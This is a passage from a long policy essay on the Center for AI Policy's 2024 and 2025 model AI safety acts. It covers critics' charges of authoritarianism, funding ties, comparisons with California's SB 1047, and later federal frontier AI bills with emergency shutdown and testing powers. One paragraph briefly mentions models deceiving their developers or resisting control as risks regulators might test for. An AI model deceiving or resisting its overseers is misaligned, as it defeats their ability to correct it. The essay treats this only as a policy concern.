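But the act exposed very little that the Center for AI Policy had hidden. The center had already outlined the act's main powers in its August 2023 job advertisement. Chilson himself quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and more pessimistic group, which wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written in Time magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The radicals had already publicly asked for much more than the act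 contains, so it can't mark the limit of what they would do.

The model bill asked for less than CAIP would have liked. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than mandatory audits, if anyone could enact and enforce it. CAIP did not ask for one because congressional staff met the idea with "blank stares". It based its model bills partly on a guess about what Congress would listen to. Critics may well find that alarming, but it weakens the claim that a bill shows how far its drafters would go.

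Chilson had a good case that the act is authoritarian when he cited the ratchet and officials' discretion over permits, but a poor one when he cited weather forecasting and the supposedly unchecked emergency powers. Even a reader who fully accepts his verdict could doubt that it implies anything about SB 1047.

### Money and ideas in common

SB 1047's sponsor, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is easy to confuse with CAIP. Both groups registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. He wrote that they drew money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backs. He did not specify which organisation had funded which group.

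Tallinn probably helped fund both CAIP and CAIS. CAIP acknowledges seed funding through an organisation he sponsors, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists a $1 million grant from him to CAIS in 2024, though the entry is flagged "needs attention".

CAIP also has personal ties to effective altruism. Green-Lowe has said he has been an effective altruist for 15 years. A Thomas Larsen, apparently CAIP's founder, helped write the report on an effective altruist fund that paid out about $12 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Green-Lowe did not dispute any of this in his letter to Reason.

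Chilson also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, months before CAIP existed. His grants therefore could not have launched CAIP. CAIS is more open to this criticism because it received about $6.5 million from the exchange in 2022.

A common donor is still weak evidence of a common plan. Tallinn also led an early funding round for Anthropic, one of the companies the act would regulate most heavily, but that doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the act. SB 1047 had other sponsors too, including the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

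Chilson blamed longtermism, the view that future lives count about as much as present ones, for leading people to treat any risk of extinction as infinitely bad. But people can want strict rules without accepting longtermism. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, not counting future people.

He missed a better argument for linking the groups. In her Techdirt review of the year, *2024* (2024), Weiss-Blatt wrote that CAIS had earlier proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the model act would begin to impose any duties. If her account is right, CAIS, the sponsor of the milder bill, had once wanted something harsher than CAIP's draft, at least for open models. That proposal would be more direct evidence of what CAIS thought than a list of donors.

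### SB 1047 and the act compared

Chilson conceded that California's SB 1047 was milder but thought it could have "a similarly authoritarian effect". The table compares the act with SB 1047 roughly as that bill stood when he wrote.

| | 2024 model act | SB 1047, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Agency permit for a high-concern system | Developer writes its own safety plan and certifies that it complies |
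| Starting threshold | 10^24 FLOP for registration and monthly tests | 10^26 FLOP |
| New public body | Federal agency that grants and refuses permits | State division that receives certifications and issues guidance |
| Stopping a system | Order from the Administrator or, in a declared emergency, full emergency powers | Court order at the Attorney General's request |
| Criminal penalties | Felonies and misdemeanours, some with long prison terms | Perjury, for lying in a certification |
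| Lawsuits for harm | By victims and the government, with strict liability | By the Attorney General |

The biggest difference between the bills is that SB 1047 had no permits. A developer that had written its safety plan could train its model unless a court stopped it. Chilson wrote that the new Frontier Model Division could block a research proposal, or approve a plan and later punish the company for it, but the bill did not require developers to get the division's approval for their plans.

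He also wrote that developers would have to prove in advance that their product could "never" cause critical damage. The bill required reasonable assurance, which is a weaker standard than proof. In his next sentence, he complained that the bill used variations of the word "reasonable" more than 30 times.

Chilson was closer to the truth on shutdowns. Developers had to be able to switch off models under their control, and cloud companies had to be able to cut off a customer's training run. There was much less basis for his claim that the governor would gain "emergency authorities". The bill provided for a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim an AI emergency, and California governors can already proclaim emergencies. Chilson also called Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, a state representative and described the bill as moving through the "House". Wiener was a state senator,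 and California's lower chamber is the Assembly. These slips suggest that Chilson knew the California bill less well than the federal draft, though they don't refute his argument.

The pairing depends on Chilson's prediction that "E.A.-influenced AI doomers" would run the division and give vague words the strictest possible meaning. If he had been right, the opinions behind the model act would have mattered a good deal in Sacramento. But the division could not have settled the meaning of "reasonable" by itself, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge.

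In August 2024 Wiener removed both the division and the perjury penalty to win over opponents. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Techdirt, he called for workable regulation based on evidence. He also objected that the bill left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of Chilson's complaint.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which mainly makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reported. If SB 1047 was a disguised version of the model act, its supporters gave up the part that most resembled the act with little resistance. They may have taken what they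 could get, but in that case neither the amendments nor the mild wording that Chilson found suspicious is evidence of their aims.

### Similar arguments by other critics

Other critics treated policy proposals as admissions of what the AI safety movement wants. Brian Chau did so in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, which discussed a July 2023 paper by researchers from think tanks, universities and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed safety standards, reporting to regulators and, as one option, licensing. Chau wrote that the researchers were "EA-affiliated" and had independently concluded that total authoritarianism was necessary.

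Chau reached this conclusion largely by rewording the paper's claims. The paper described three problems for regulators: models can develop unexpected abilities, it is hard to make a deployed model reliably safe, and copies of models spread. Chau called all three synonyms for freedom. He ended by putting his own parody in quotation marks, as if the authors had announced that "freedom is the enemy".

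Chau also praised the paper in a way that resembles Zvi's view of the model act. He called it a "competent crackdown strategy" that would work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it. He preferred it to plans for policing what AI systems write, because it would at least leave ordinary users alone. Chilson's version of the argument is stronger because he could quote a clause about guards from the statute, while Chau had to infer the totalitarianism.

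Weiss-Blatt came closer to using the act. In her review for Techdirt, she used CAIP as the first example of how AI safety advocacy "became more authoritarian" in 2024. She quoted the group's goal as a "strict licensing regime", a clampdown on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. She did not name the act, though the quoted passage is a recognisable, if harsh, summary of it. The passage does not appear in CAIP's April announcement, and "clamp down" would be an odd way for a group to describe its own programme.

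Her list supports a broader claim than Chilson's evidence does, because it covers several organisations. It includes proposals for a 20-year pause and for a ban on the open release of advanced models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, as well as Gladstone AI's suggestion of jail for some people who release models. These groups disagreed about thresholds and methods, but all wanted binding limits on the most capable systems.

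Critics made little documented use of the act itself. Chilson is the only one known to have centered an article on it. Duffield, Mittelsteadt and Johnson made short comments, and although Duffield works at Cato, his remark was not a Cato publication. None of the *AI Panic* posts that Weiss-Blatt lists names the act in its title. There is no documented discussion of it by the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, or in Dean Ball's newsletter, though either may have mentioned it in passing.

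Arguments about the movement's money spread much further. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research on donors to argue that campaigners had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. A later report by the Bull Moose Project, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. The report placed Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at the centre of the network. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the totals probably include a lot of money unrelated to AI.

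### How far CAIP spoke for others

CAIP was a small part of this network. Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist money for work on AI risk at $1.6 billion. About nine-tenths of that consists of Open Philanthropy's grants and the resources of the Future of Life Institute, which had received a huge donation in cryptocurrency. In 2025, CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its team going, or a thousandth of her total.

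No large safety organisation is known to have endorsed the act. CAIP linked its draft to Gladstone's plan, but there is no sign that Gladstone endorsed the draft. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, specialised in more moderate bills, and that CAIP was one of very few organisations willing to lobby openly for mandatory safety standards. He was giving a reason to fund CAIP, but he was also admitting that CAIP was unusual.

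Parts of the act had much wider support. The Future of Life Institute, in recommendations following the Senate's 2024 roadmap on AI, asked for joint and several liability for harm from advanced general-purpose systems. It wanted strict liability for the most capable systems and, for the next tier down, a presumption of negligence unless the developer showed otherwise.

Licensing also had support outside the movement. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licences for advanced models. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed the idea and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called the framework "a strong and positive step". Blumenthal's office had an AI fellow at the time from Horizon, a programme that Open Philanthropy funded, but that is a poor explanation for the views of two senators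 and the president of Microsoft.

The movement's funders gave CAIP little help in 2025. The year before, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others, and all of them turned him down, including MIRI, which Chilson had used to illustrate the movement's extremism. CAIP's income fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month.

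The funders' refusals show that CAIP had no mandate to speak for the big donors, even if they privately liked its ideas, but they don't show that the movement had disowned the act. Green-Lowe reported that no funder gave him any specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. Larsen had also left in spring 2024, which may have worried donors who knew him personally. The group was by then promoting a less bureaucratic bill, so distaste for the permits in the 2024 act would be a strange reason to stop funding CAIP.

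Chilson's side can answer these objections better by pointing to the reactions of people independent of CAIP. Zvi summarized the act as eleven ideas and strongly agreed with seven, including monitoring hardware and training runs, requiring permits for dangerous models, forbidding the most dangerous ones until someone knows how to build them safely, and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defy the rules. He called these seven "the core of any sane regulatory regime". He also supported strict liability if the terms were reasonable.

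The three remaining ideas were broad discretion for the agency, emergency powers for the President and the creation of a new agency. Zvi was unsure about all three, though he could think of no better alternative to the first two. Chilson found these same features the most authoritarian. Robins, Zvi's volunteer reader, said he would be "thrilled" by something like the bill.

A critic can fairly say that some thoughtful supporters of AI safety want the government to license frontier models and to be able to stop them. Attributing the act's particular thresholds or its 20% clause to them would be a stretch, since Zvi objected to both. Two readers are also a small sample, and only Robins took up Zvi's public invitation, which suggests that most of the movement had not read the bill.

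### Whether the act hurt its own cause

Johnson predicted that the bill's incompetence would set back regulation. Zvi suspected that Johnson was trying to make the prediction come true by getting people to believe it, and noted that Democrats and Republicans constantly accuse each other of incompetence for the same reason. The political professional Zvi consulted called the bill "a very good v1".

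This is some evidence against Johnson, but it comes from one anonymous acquaintance and concerns drafting more than politics. The text had flaws, including a reference to the wrong section and an invitation to judges to rewrite the law. A well-drafted bill can also still frighten legislators. Zvi himself came close to this view when he wrote that the critics objected because the act would do its job, and they did not want that job done.

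Chilson wrote on X that the act "should SLAM the Overton window shut". The Overton window is the range of ideas that politicians can support without looking extreme. Robins hoped the act would have the opposite effect, and Zvi thought it had made this kind of framework much more likely. In the usual theory, a severe proposal can either make a milder one look moderate or discredit it by association. Chilson was trying to discredit SB 1047 by associating it with the act.

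There is very little evidence that the act swayed legislators in either direction. No legislator sponsored it. Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills. He did not name the offices, and none of the bills passed. These contacts may show that CAIP was a useful lobbyist, but they don't show that anyone in Congress used the act.

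Opinion in Washington turned against strict AI rules in 2024. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told Politico that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about AI models, as quoted in a forum discussion of *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. In December a bipartisan House task force found limited evidence for restricting open models. By May 2025 Green-Lowe himself put any binding requirement on American developers at "the very edge of the Overton window".

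There are more obvious causes for this than a draft with no sponsor, though Chilson might count it as the window closing. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times what CAIP needed to operate for a year, and voters elected a President who had promised to repeal his predecessor's order on AI.

Licensing returned to the policy debate anyway. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval (Reason, 2025). In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary "in name only". CAIP's draft probably had little influence on either the bill or the framework. The administration was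 reacting to much more powerful models, and the two senators had proposed licences seven months before CAIP released the act.

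## How the authors defended the bill and rewrote it in 2025

CAIP sometimes offered the 2024 model act as material for legislators to borrow from and sometimes urged Congress to pass it. The difference affects Chilson's argument, because a draft is better evidence of what its authors want if they lobby for it than if they wrote it to start a discussion.

### What CAIP said the act was for

In its 2023 launch post, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) initially planned to write legislative text, lobby for it at once and "pass meaningful legislation this policy window". It contrasted this approach with that of organisations that develop ideas and build influence for later use. CAIP believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and it wanted a law that would enable them to do so.

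When the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced AI Act (RAAIA) in April 2024, it hoped that congressional offices would use "part or all" of the act "to inform their approach to AI safety". Green-Lowe said in that month's press release that federal legislation "must be passed", though not that it had to be this act. But three months later, he wrote in his letter to Reason that it was "crucial that Congress swiftly passes RAAIA".

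These statements are compatible, since a lobbyist can want a whole bill and still welcome part of it. But the letter would contradict any claim that Chilson was attacking a mere thought experiment, and Green-Lowe did not make that claim.

In May 2025 Green-Lowe called the model legislation, by then in its second edition, "a valuable proof of concept" and "a concrete reference point for discussing improvements and trade-offs". He thought CAIP had shown that someone could write a comprehensive AI safety bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had released a one-page framework in September 2023 but no bill. Four other senators had turned a two-page framework into a bill, but it dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. The comparison supports Green-Lowe's claim that CAIP's draft was unusually complete, though it doesn't show that legislators used the draft as a reference point.

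By then he was also more patient. He wrote that CAIP had no particular year in mind for getting its act through Congress. It wanted legislators to find its proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood", so that they would have a plan ready when something made them act. That something could be a mass movement or a "warning shot", an AI disaster big enough to change politics but small enough to leave the government working. His examples from other fields included the 11 September 2001 attacks, which led to the Patriot Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to a major banking law. He thought AI safety advocates had wasted an opening in spring 2023 because they had no legislative text to offer.

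This is hard to reconcile with the word "swiftly". Green-Lowe may have changed his mind after a year in which Congress did very little, or he may have written to Reason the way advocates usually write to magazines.

The Patriot Act is an awkward example to use with libertarians, who have complained about it ever since Congress passed it within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. An AI bill kept ready for a disaster would worry them for the same reason. Green-Lowe could answer that a text people have argued over for years should be better than one that officials wrote in a panic. If so, critics like Chilson helped by searching the bill for bad clauses.

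On its web page for the 2025 version, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called the legislation a "template" and "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress. It also called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It still offered to help offices write a compromise bill or split off a small portion, and said it did not need the credit. Since a compromise would fall short of that minimum, CAIP was willing to accept less than it thought necessary, which is normal in politics, but it did not regard the harsher parts as optional.

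### The July 2024 Action Plan

Sixteen days after Green-Lowe's letter, CAIP asked Congress for much less. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) contains three short proposals, which CAIP called "consensus-driven". The first would write cybersecurity standards for AI into law and strengthen them. The second would require preparations for current and more distant AI emergencies. The third would give whistleblowers better protection, and perhaps payment, while respecting companies' trade secrets.

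CAIP explained that an election year left Congress little time for major legislation. It cited deepfakes and fraud to show the urgency and did not mention extinction, although at its launch it had promised to be explicit with policymakers about extinction risk.

All three subjects also appear in the 2024 model act, but the plan took only the mild part of each. It covers emergency preparation, for example, but gives nobody the power to close a laboratory. The announcement contained no permits, no new liability for developers and no prison terms.

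The plan probably reflects what CAIP thought it could get in 2024, rather than a decision to give up on the rest. CAIP took the same approach the following year. It offered a new Action Plan to offices that found the rewritten act too much, with three "bite-sized" policies on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. It also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, which Congress has to pass in some form.

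CAIP endorsed other people's bills on a similar basis. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight of them, including bills to protect AI whistleblowers, improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and put location checks on exported chips. The most ambitious was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the Senate bill with a threshold a hundred times that of the 2024 model act. CAIP endorsed it even though Green-Lowe complained that it did nothing about AI systems that might pursue their own goals.

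Chilson could read all this as the same programme introduced in stages, and CAIP gave him some support by writing that "every step toward these policies is a step in the right direction". But Congress could protect whistleblowers one year and refuse to license AI models the next, so people who dislike the whole programme can still judge each bill separately.

### The 2025 model act

CAIP released the rewritten act on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as "a more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on "bureaucracy and administrative law". The most obvious reason for the change is that Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the previous November.

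Under the new scheme, an independent auditor would examine a frontier system and certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and then issue a deployment permit, demand more safeguards first, or block the release.

The 2025 column of the table follows CAIP's and Green-Lowe's own descriptions, which naturally emphasise the moderate parts.

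| | 2024 model act | 2025 model act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks safety | Panels of agency officials, with help from private evaluators | Private auditors, then the Frontier AI Administration |
| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP for registration and tests; dangerous or frontier-level capability for permits | Developers who spend under $1 billion on training are exempt, and so is narrow AI |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
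| Open source | No application fee and a promise of fair treatment, but the same scoring | No special rule announced |
| Chips | A form for even one covered chip, according to Chilson | Reports from wholesalers who sell at least 100 in a quarter |
| Liability | Strict, joint and several, with lawsuits by victims and the government | A standard of care; joint and several for catastrophes; private suits only for losses of $1 billion or more |
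| Criminal penalties | Felonies and misdemeanours | Not among the key provisions CAIP listed |
| Emergency powers | The Administrator alone at first, then the President for up to a year | Immediate government action against catastrophic harm or loss of control |
| Compensation | None reported | For innocent parties after an emergency intervention |

The $1 billion exemption is the largest change. If an H100 chip does useful work at the rate assumed earlier for the chip registry and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and $1 billion buys roughly 7×10^26 FLOP. The threshold at which the law starts to matter therefore rose about 700-fold. Zvi had thought the original threshold too low, but he had not asked for an increase anywhere near this large.

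CAIP did not say in its announcement whether the $1 billion applied to spending on one model or on all of a developer's training. The difference matters for open models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released with open weights in July 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours to train, or some $62 million at the same price. Meta would have been exempt if the rule counted a single training run, but probably not if it counted all the company's spending on training. A university or volunteer project would have been exempt either way.

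### Why private auditors

Green-Lowe argued that outside evaluators were too weak because companies hired them voluntarily. A developer could give them a preview version of the model, rush them or leave them out. If the law required an audit and the government could block a release over bad results, the evaluators could insist on proper access and report what they found.

He seems to have expected audits to be fairly quick. When he discussed competition with China, he imagined a delay of "three extra weeks" to test a model fully. Under the 2024 act, two rounds of permit applications could have taken up to 120 days.

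Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. CAIP proposed to address this problem with a government office that had enough technical staff to notice a bad audit. But such an office needs expert officials with considerable power, so the private auditors only partly replace the bureaucracy.

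The plan also differs from Ball's voluntary certification scheme of the same year. CAIP's plan would be mandatory for the largest developers and did not offer them immunity from lawsuits in return.

### Which objections the new version met

Several of the changes match critics' earlier complaints. The Center for AI Policy says the 2025 act exempts narrow AI, so Green-Lowe's reply to Chilson about weather forecasting fits the second version much better than the first.

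The chip rule also moved closer to Chilson's position. Only wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter would have to report, so a student selling a gaming computer would not. Green-Lowe said the aim was to learn who was accumulating chips, and reporting large sales serves that purpose nearly as well as reporting every gift.

In discussing liability, CAIP used the term "standard of care", which comes from negligence law, and Green-Lowe wrote about holding developers to the "foreseeable consequences" of their actions. The first act, by contrast, had stopped developers from arguing that nobody could have foreseen their model's misalignment. Neither CAIP nor Green-Lowe said outright that strict liability had been dropped. The new limit on private lawsuits is clearer, and it is severe. The residents in the earlier example of the poisoned water supply could not have sued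 under the 2025 act, because their $100 million in losses was only a tenth of the minimum. They would have had to rely on ordinary state law.

These changes don't prove that the critics persuaded CAIP. Green-Lowe had read Chilson's article, and he may have taken more from it than he admitted in his letter. But he had also spent a year talking to congressional staff, who he said listened to the idea of mandatory audits with "respectful interest". An advocate who wanted Republican votes would have made most of the same cuts even if he hadn't read Reason.

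Green-Lowe did not say whether the new version kept the 20% clause, which would have let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had cancelled. His remark about relying less on administrative law suggests that CAIP had cut back that part of the text.

### Which objections it left standing

Duffield's complaint still applies, because the largest developers would need the government's permission before releasing a model. CAIP may even have slightly weakened its constitutional position, because the deployment permit it kept was the hardest of the four to defend under the First Amendment.

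The worry about officials' discretion also still applies. An auditor's approval would not entitle a company to a permit, since the agency could ask for additional safeguards. A developer that had paid for a long audit could still be refused a permit for a reason nobody had mentioned beforehand.

CAIP had not changed its mind about the agency's independence either. Chilson had objected to an agency funded by its own fees and fines. As an example of the kind of edit CAIP had persuaded congressional offices to accept, Green-Lowe cited making sure that safety officials "remain financially independent".

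The 2025 version kept the emergency powers and added compensation. Green-Lowe defended the powers with an argument similar to Zvi's. He thought that without a legal plan, officials might waste days finding out what they were allowed to do, or might overreact to a marginal threat by nationalising all advanced AI.

Green-Lowe said that CAIP was not advocating a pause in AI development but wanted the government to have a "pause button". Under existing law, a government that wanted a moratorium would first have to find the data centres, hire experts and agree on which models counted as advanced, which he thought would take at least several months. He recommended the 2025 act to supporters of a moratorium because it would start that work immediately. Larsen had asked for a "stop button" in 2023, so CAIP had kept its central aim through both the change of leader and the rewriting of the act.

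Green-Lowe preferred Congress to presidents and state legislatures partly because Congress "very rarely repeals its own laws", so he expected a good law to last. Critics who disliked the ratchet in the first act would expect a bad law to last just as long. A former CAIP employee later suggested that people with this worry could propose an expiry date or a requirement for Congress to renew the law periodically, which implies that the act contained neither.

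### The complaint that the act was too prescriptive

In 2025 Green-Lowe posted an appeal for donations on a forum for effective altruists, where one commenter made nearly the opposite criticism of the new act to Chilson's. The commenter called its definition of a frontier model "extremely prescriptive" because in some cases it used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows whether danger begins at that number. The law would cover systems it was never meant to cover if ordinary models grew past the threshold, and it might miss dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less computing. The commenter thought Congress should write a broad definition and leave such details to the agency.

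Green-Lowe replied that the act already let the agency change the details. He quoted section 6, which gives the Administrator "full power" to make rules, including the power to "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in the definitions. A Deputy Administrator for Standards would be responsible for keeping the rules current. He thought it unreasonable to criticise the bill for lacking a feature that it "very much does have".

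He was right about the thresholds. But the commenter had also argued that the methods of regulation might go out of date, and the power to change thresholds does not solve that. The Administrator could change which developers need an audit, but presumably could not replace audits with something better. Another participant thought it unreasonable to expect any law to allow for this, since Congress could always pass a new one.

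Libertarian critics had attacked the kind of power that Green-Lowe offered as a reassurance. Section 6 was also the rulemaking section of the 2024 act, and Chilson had singled it out on X. CAIP could not have satisfied both Chilson, who wanted Congress to keep more control over the agency, and the forum commenter, who wanted Congress to leave more to it.

The clause is milder than "full power" suggests, because it requires the Administrator to follow section 553 of title 5, the ordinary federal procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments. But its stated purpose is to ensure that the definitions "continue to adequately protect against major security risks". That purpose gives the Administrator a reason to tighten a threshold as training methods improve, but does not cover loosening one that has turned out to be too strict.

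The clause may also let the Administrator change the $1 billion exemption. The Administrator could change the definition of a "high-compute AI developer", and the exemption seems likely to be part of that definition. If it is, the Administrator could lower the figure to $100 million, and so weaken CAIP's most valuable concession to smaller companies, without going back to Congress.

### The end of CAIP's campaign

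Chilson, Duffield and the other early critics are not known to have commented on the second version. They had little time to notice it before CAIP closed. In May 2025 House Republicans also passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a much bigger issue for both sides to fight over. CAIP called its act "Republican-friendly", but no Republican is known to have sponsored it.

Green-Lowe turned to individual donors within weeks of the release, after the large funders had refused. One reader gave $10,000 after considering it overnight. Another was unwilling to give alone, because money for a group about to close might achieve nothing, and wanted a scheme that would collect donations only if enough people joined. A third warned that the funders' refusal was a reason for caution, because professional funders usually know more than outsiders and rarely publish their criticisms.

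The appeal did not raise enough money. In CAIP's last newsletter, Kraus wrote that the group was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future". During its final normal week, his colleague Claudia Wilson finished an estimate of what the 2025 act would cost companies and the government. Cost is one of the first things a sceptical legislator would ask about, but CAIP was losing the staff who could present the estimate.

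The former employee blamed CAIP's own mistakes as well as the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about strategy also contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The employee also regretted that no other advocacy group seemed to be developing complete bills that could greatly reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's model bills of 2026 partly fill the gap, but they deal with liability at the state level and would not require licenses.

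The Center for AI Policy still exists legally, and it says on its home page that many of its key staff would be delighted to return if someone provided the funding. Green-Lowe and his volunteer experts still give confidential advice on draft legislation, so if a congressional office used it in a bill, outsiders reading the bill would probably never know.

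## The bill's powers in later federal proposals

Chilson treated the 2024 model act as a preview of the laws AI safety advocates would seek, and Green-Lowe hoped legislators would use it as a reference point. Members of Congress have since written at least four proposals on frontier AI, which can be compared with the act to see how much of it reappeared. None of the four has become law.

### Four proposals and their status

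Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 December 2024, with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. Under the bill, a new office in the Commerce Department would review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing one, a developer would have to run the office's test for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks and submit the results. The office could then forbid the release. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

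Hawley and Blumenthal followed on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill based on the same threshold. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, and anyone who deployed a model without joining would owe at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced.

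Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee.

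The sponsors then split the package into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills carrying most of the package had passed the House Science Committee in July, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November and a combined bill that the House could vote on in December.

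### The powers compared

| Power | 2024 model act | Romney, 2024 | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | Permit required | Office may forbid release | Must join testing; no power to refuse a model | None | None |
| Chip or data-centre reporting | Form for even one covered chip, according to Chilson | Large data centres; customer checks by chip sellers | Proposals for monitoring only | None in the summary | None |
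| Independent audit | Agency may require one | None | Outside assessments where feasible | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
| Liability to victims | Strict, joint and several | No new rule | No new rule | Leaves existing law in place | No new rule for developers; auditors mostly immune |
| Criminal penalties | Felonies and misdemeanours | Up to 10 years for releasing a forbidden model | None | None for developers in the summary | Up to 10 years for defying an emergency order |
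| Emergency shutdown | Administrator, then President | None | None | None in the summary | Secretary of Commerce |
| Changing thresholds | Agency, more easily towards strictness | Congress, on the department's advice | Department proposes; Congress must approve | Secretary may update key definitions | Under Secretary may only raise them |

Romney's bill would also let the office block a release. A company could deploy a system unless the office objected, whereas the model act would require the agency's approval before a company deployed a high-concern system. The office would not have to review every model, and the bill's text does not require a developer to wait out the 90-day review period, though the department could set timelines by regulation. A company whose release was blocked could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

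Romney's proposed office could consider only weapons and cyber risks, so it could not block a model merely for deceiving its developers or resisting control. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal covered those behaviours, which were closer to CAIP's main worry, but gave the Energy Department no power to reject a model that showed them.

Their bill is harsher than the model act in one respect. The department could ask for a model's weights, code and training data at any time, whereas Zvi lists taking possession of weights among the model act's emergency powers. The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to carry out any of these recommendations.

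None of the later proposals adopted the separate permits for hardware, training and possession of weights. The closest is the FRONTIER Act's registration rule, which would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would cover the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials would not judge whether the planned model was safe.

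Later proposals narrowed the chip registry even more. Romney's bill would require owners to report data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed. A centre with 90,000 chips would not have to be reported, yet at 40% of peak speed it could train a model past the bill's threshold in about a month. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to check customers' identities, but the standards would apply only to dealings with foreigners. The FRONTIER Act omitted hardware reporting.

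The later proposals also dropped strict liability. Hawley introduced a separate liability bill with Senator Dick Durbin in the same week as the testing bill, but it would hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The proposals kept prison terms only for people who defied a direct government order. None of the three introduced bills would make a false or incomplete filing a crime, though general federal law might still punish a lie.

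### Private auditors

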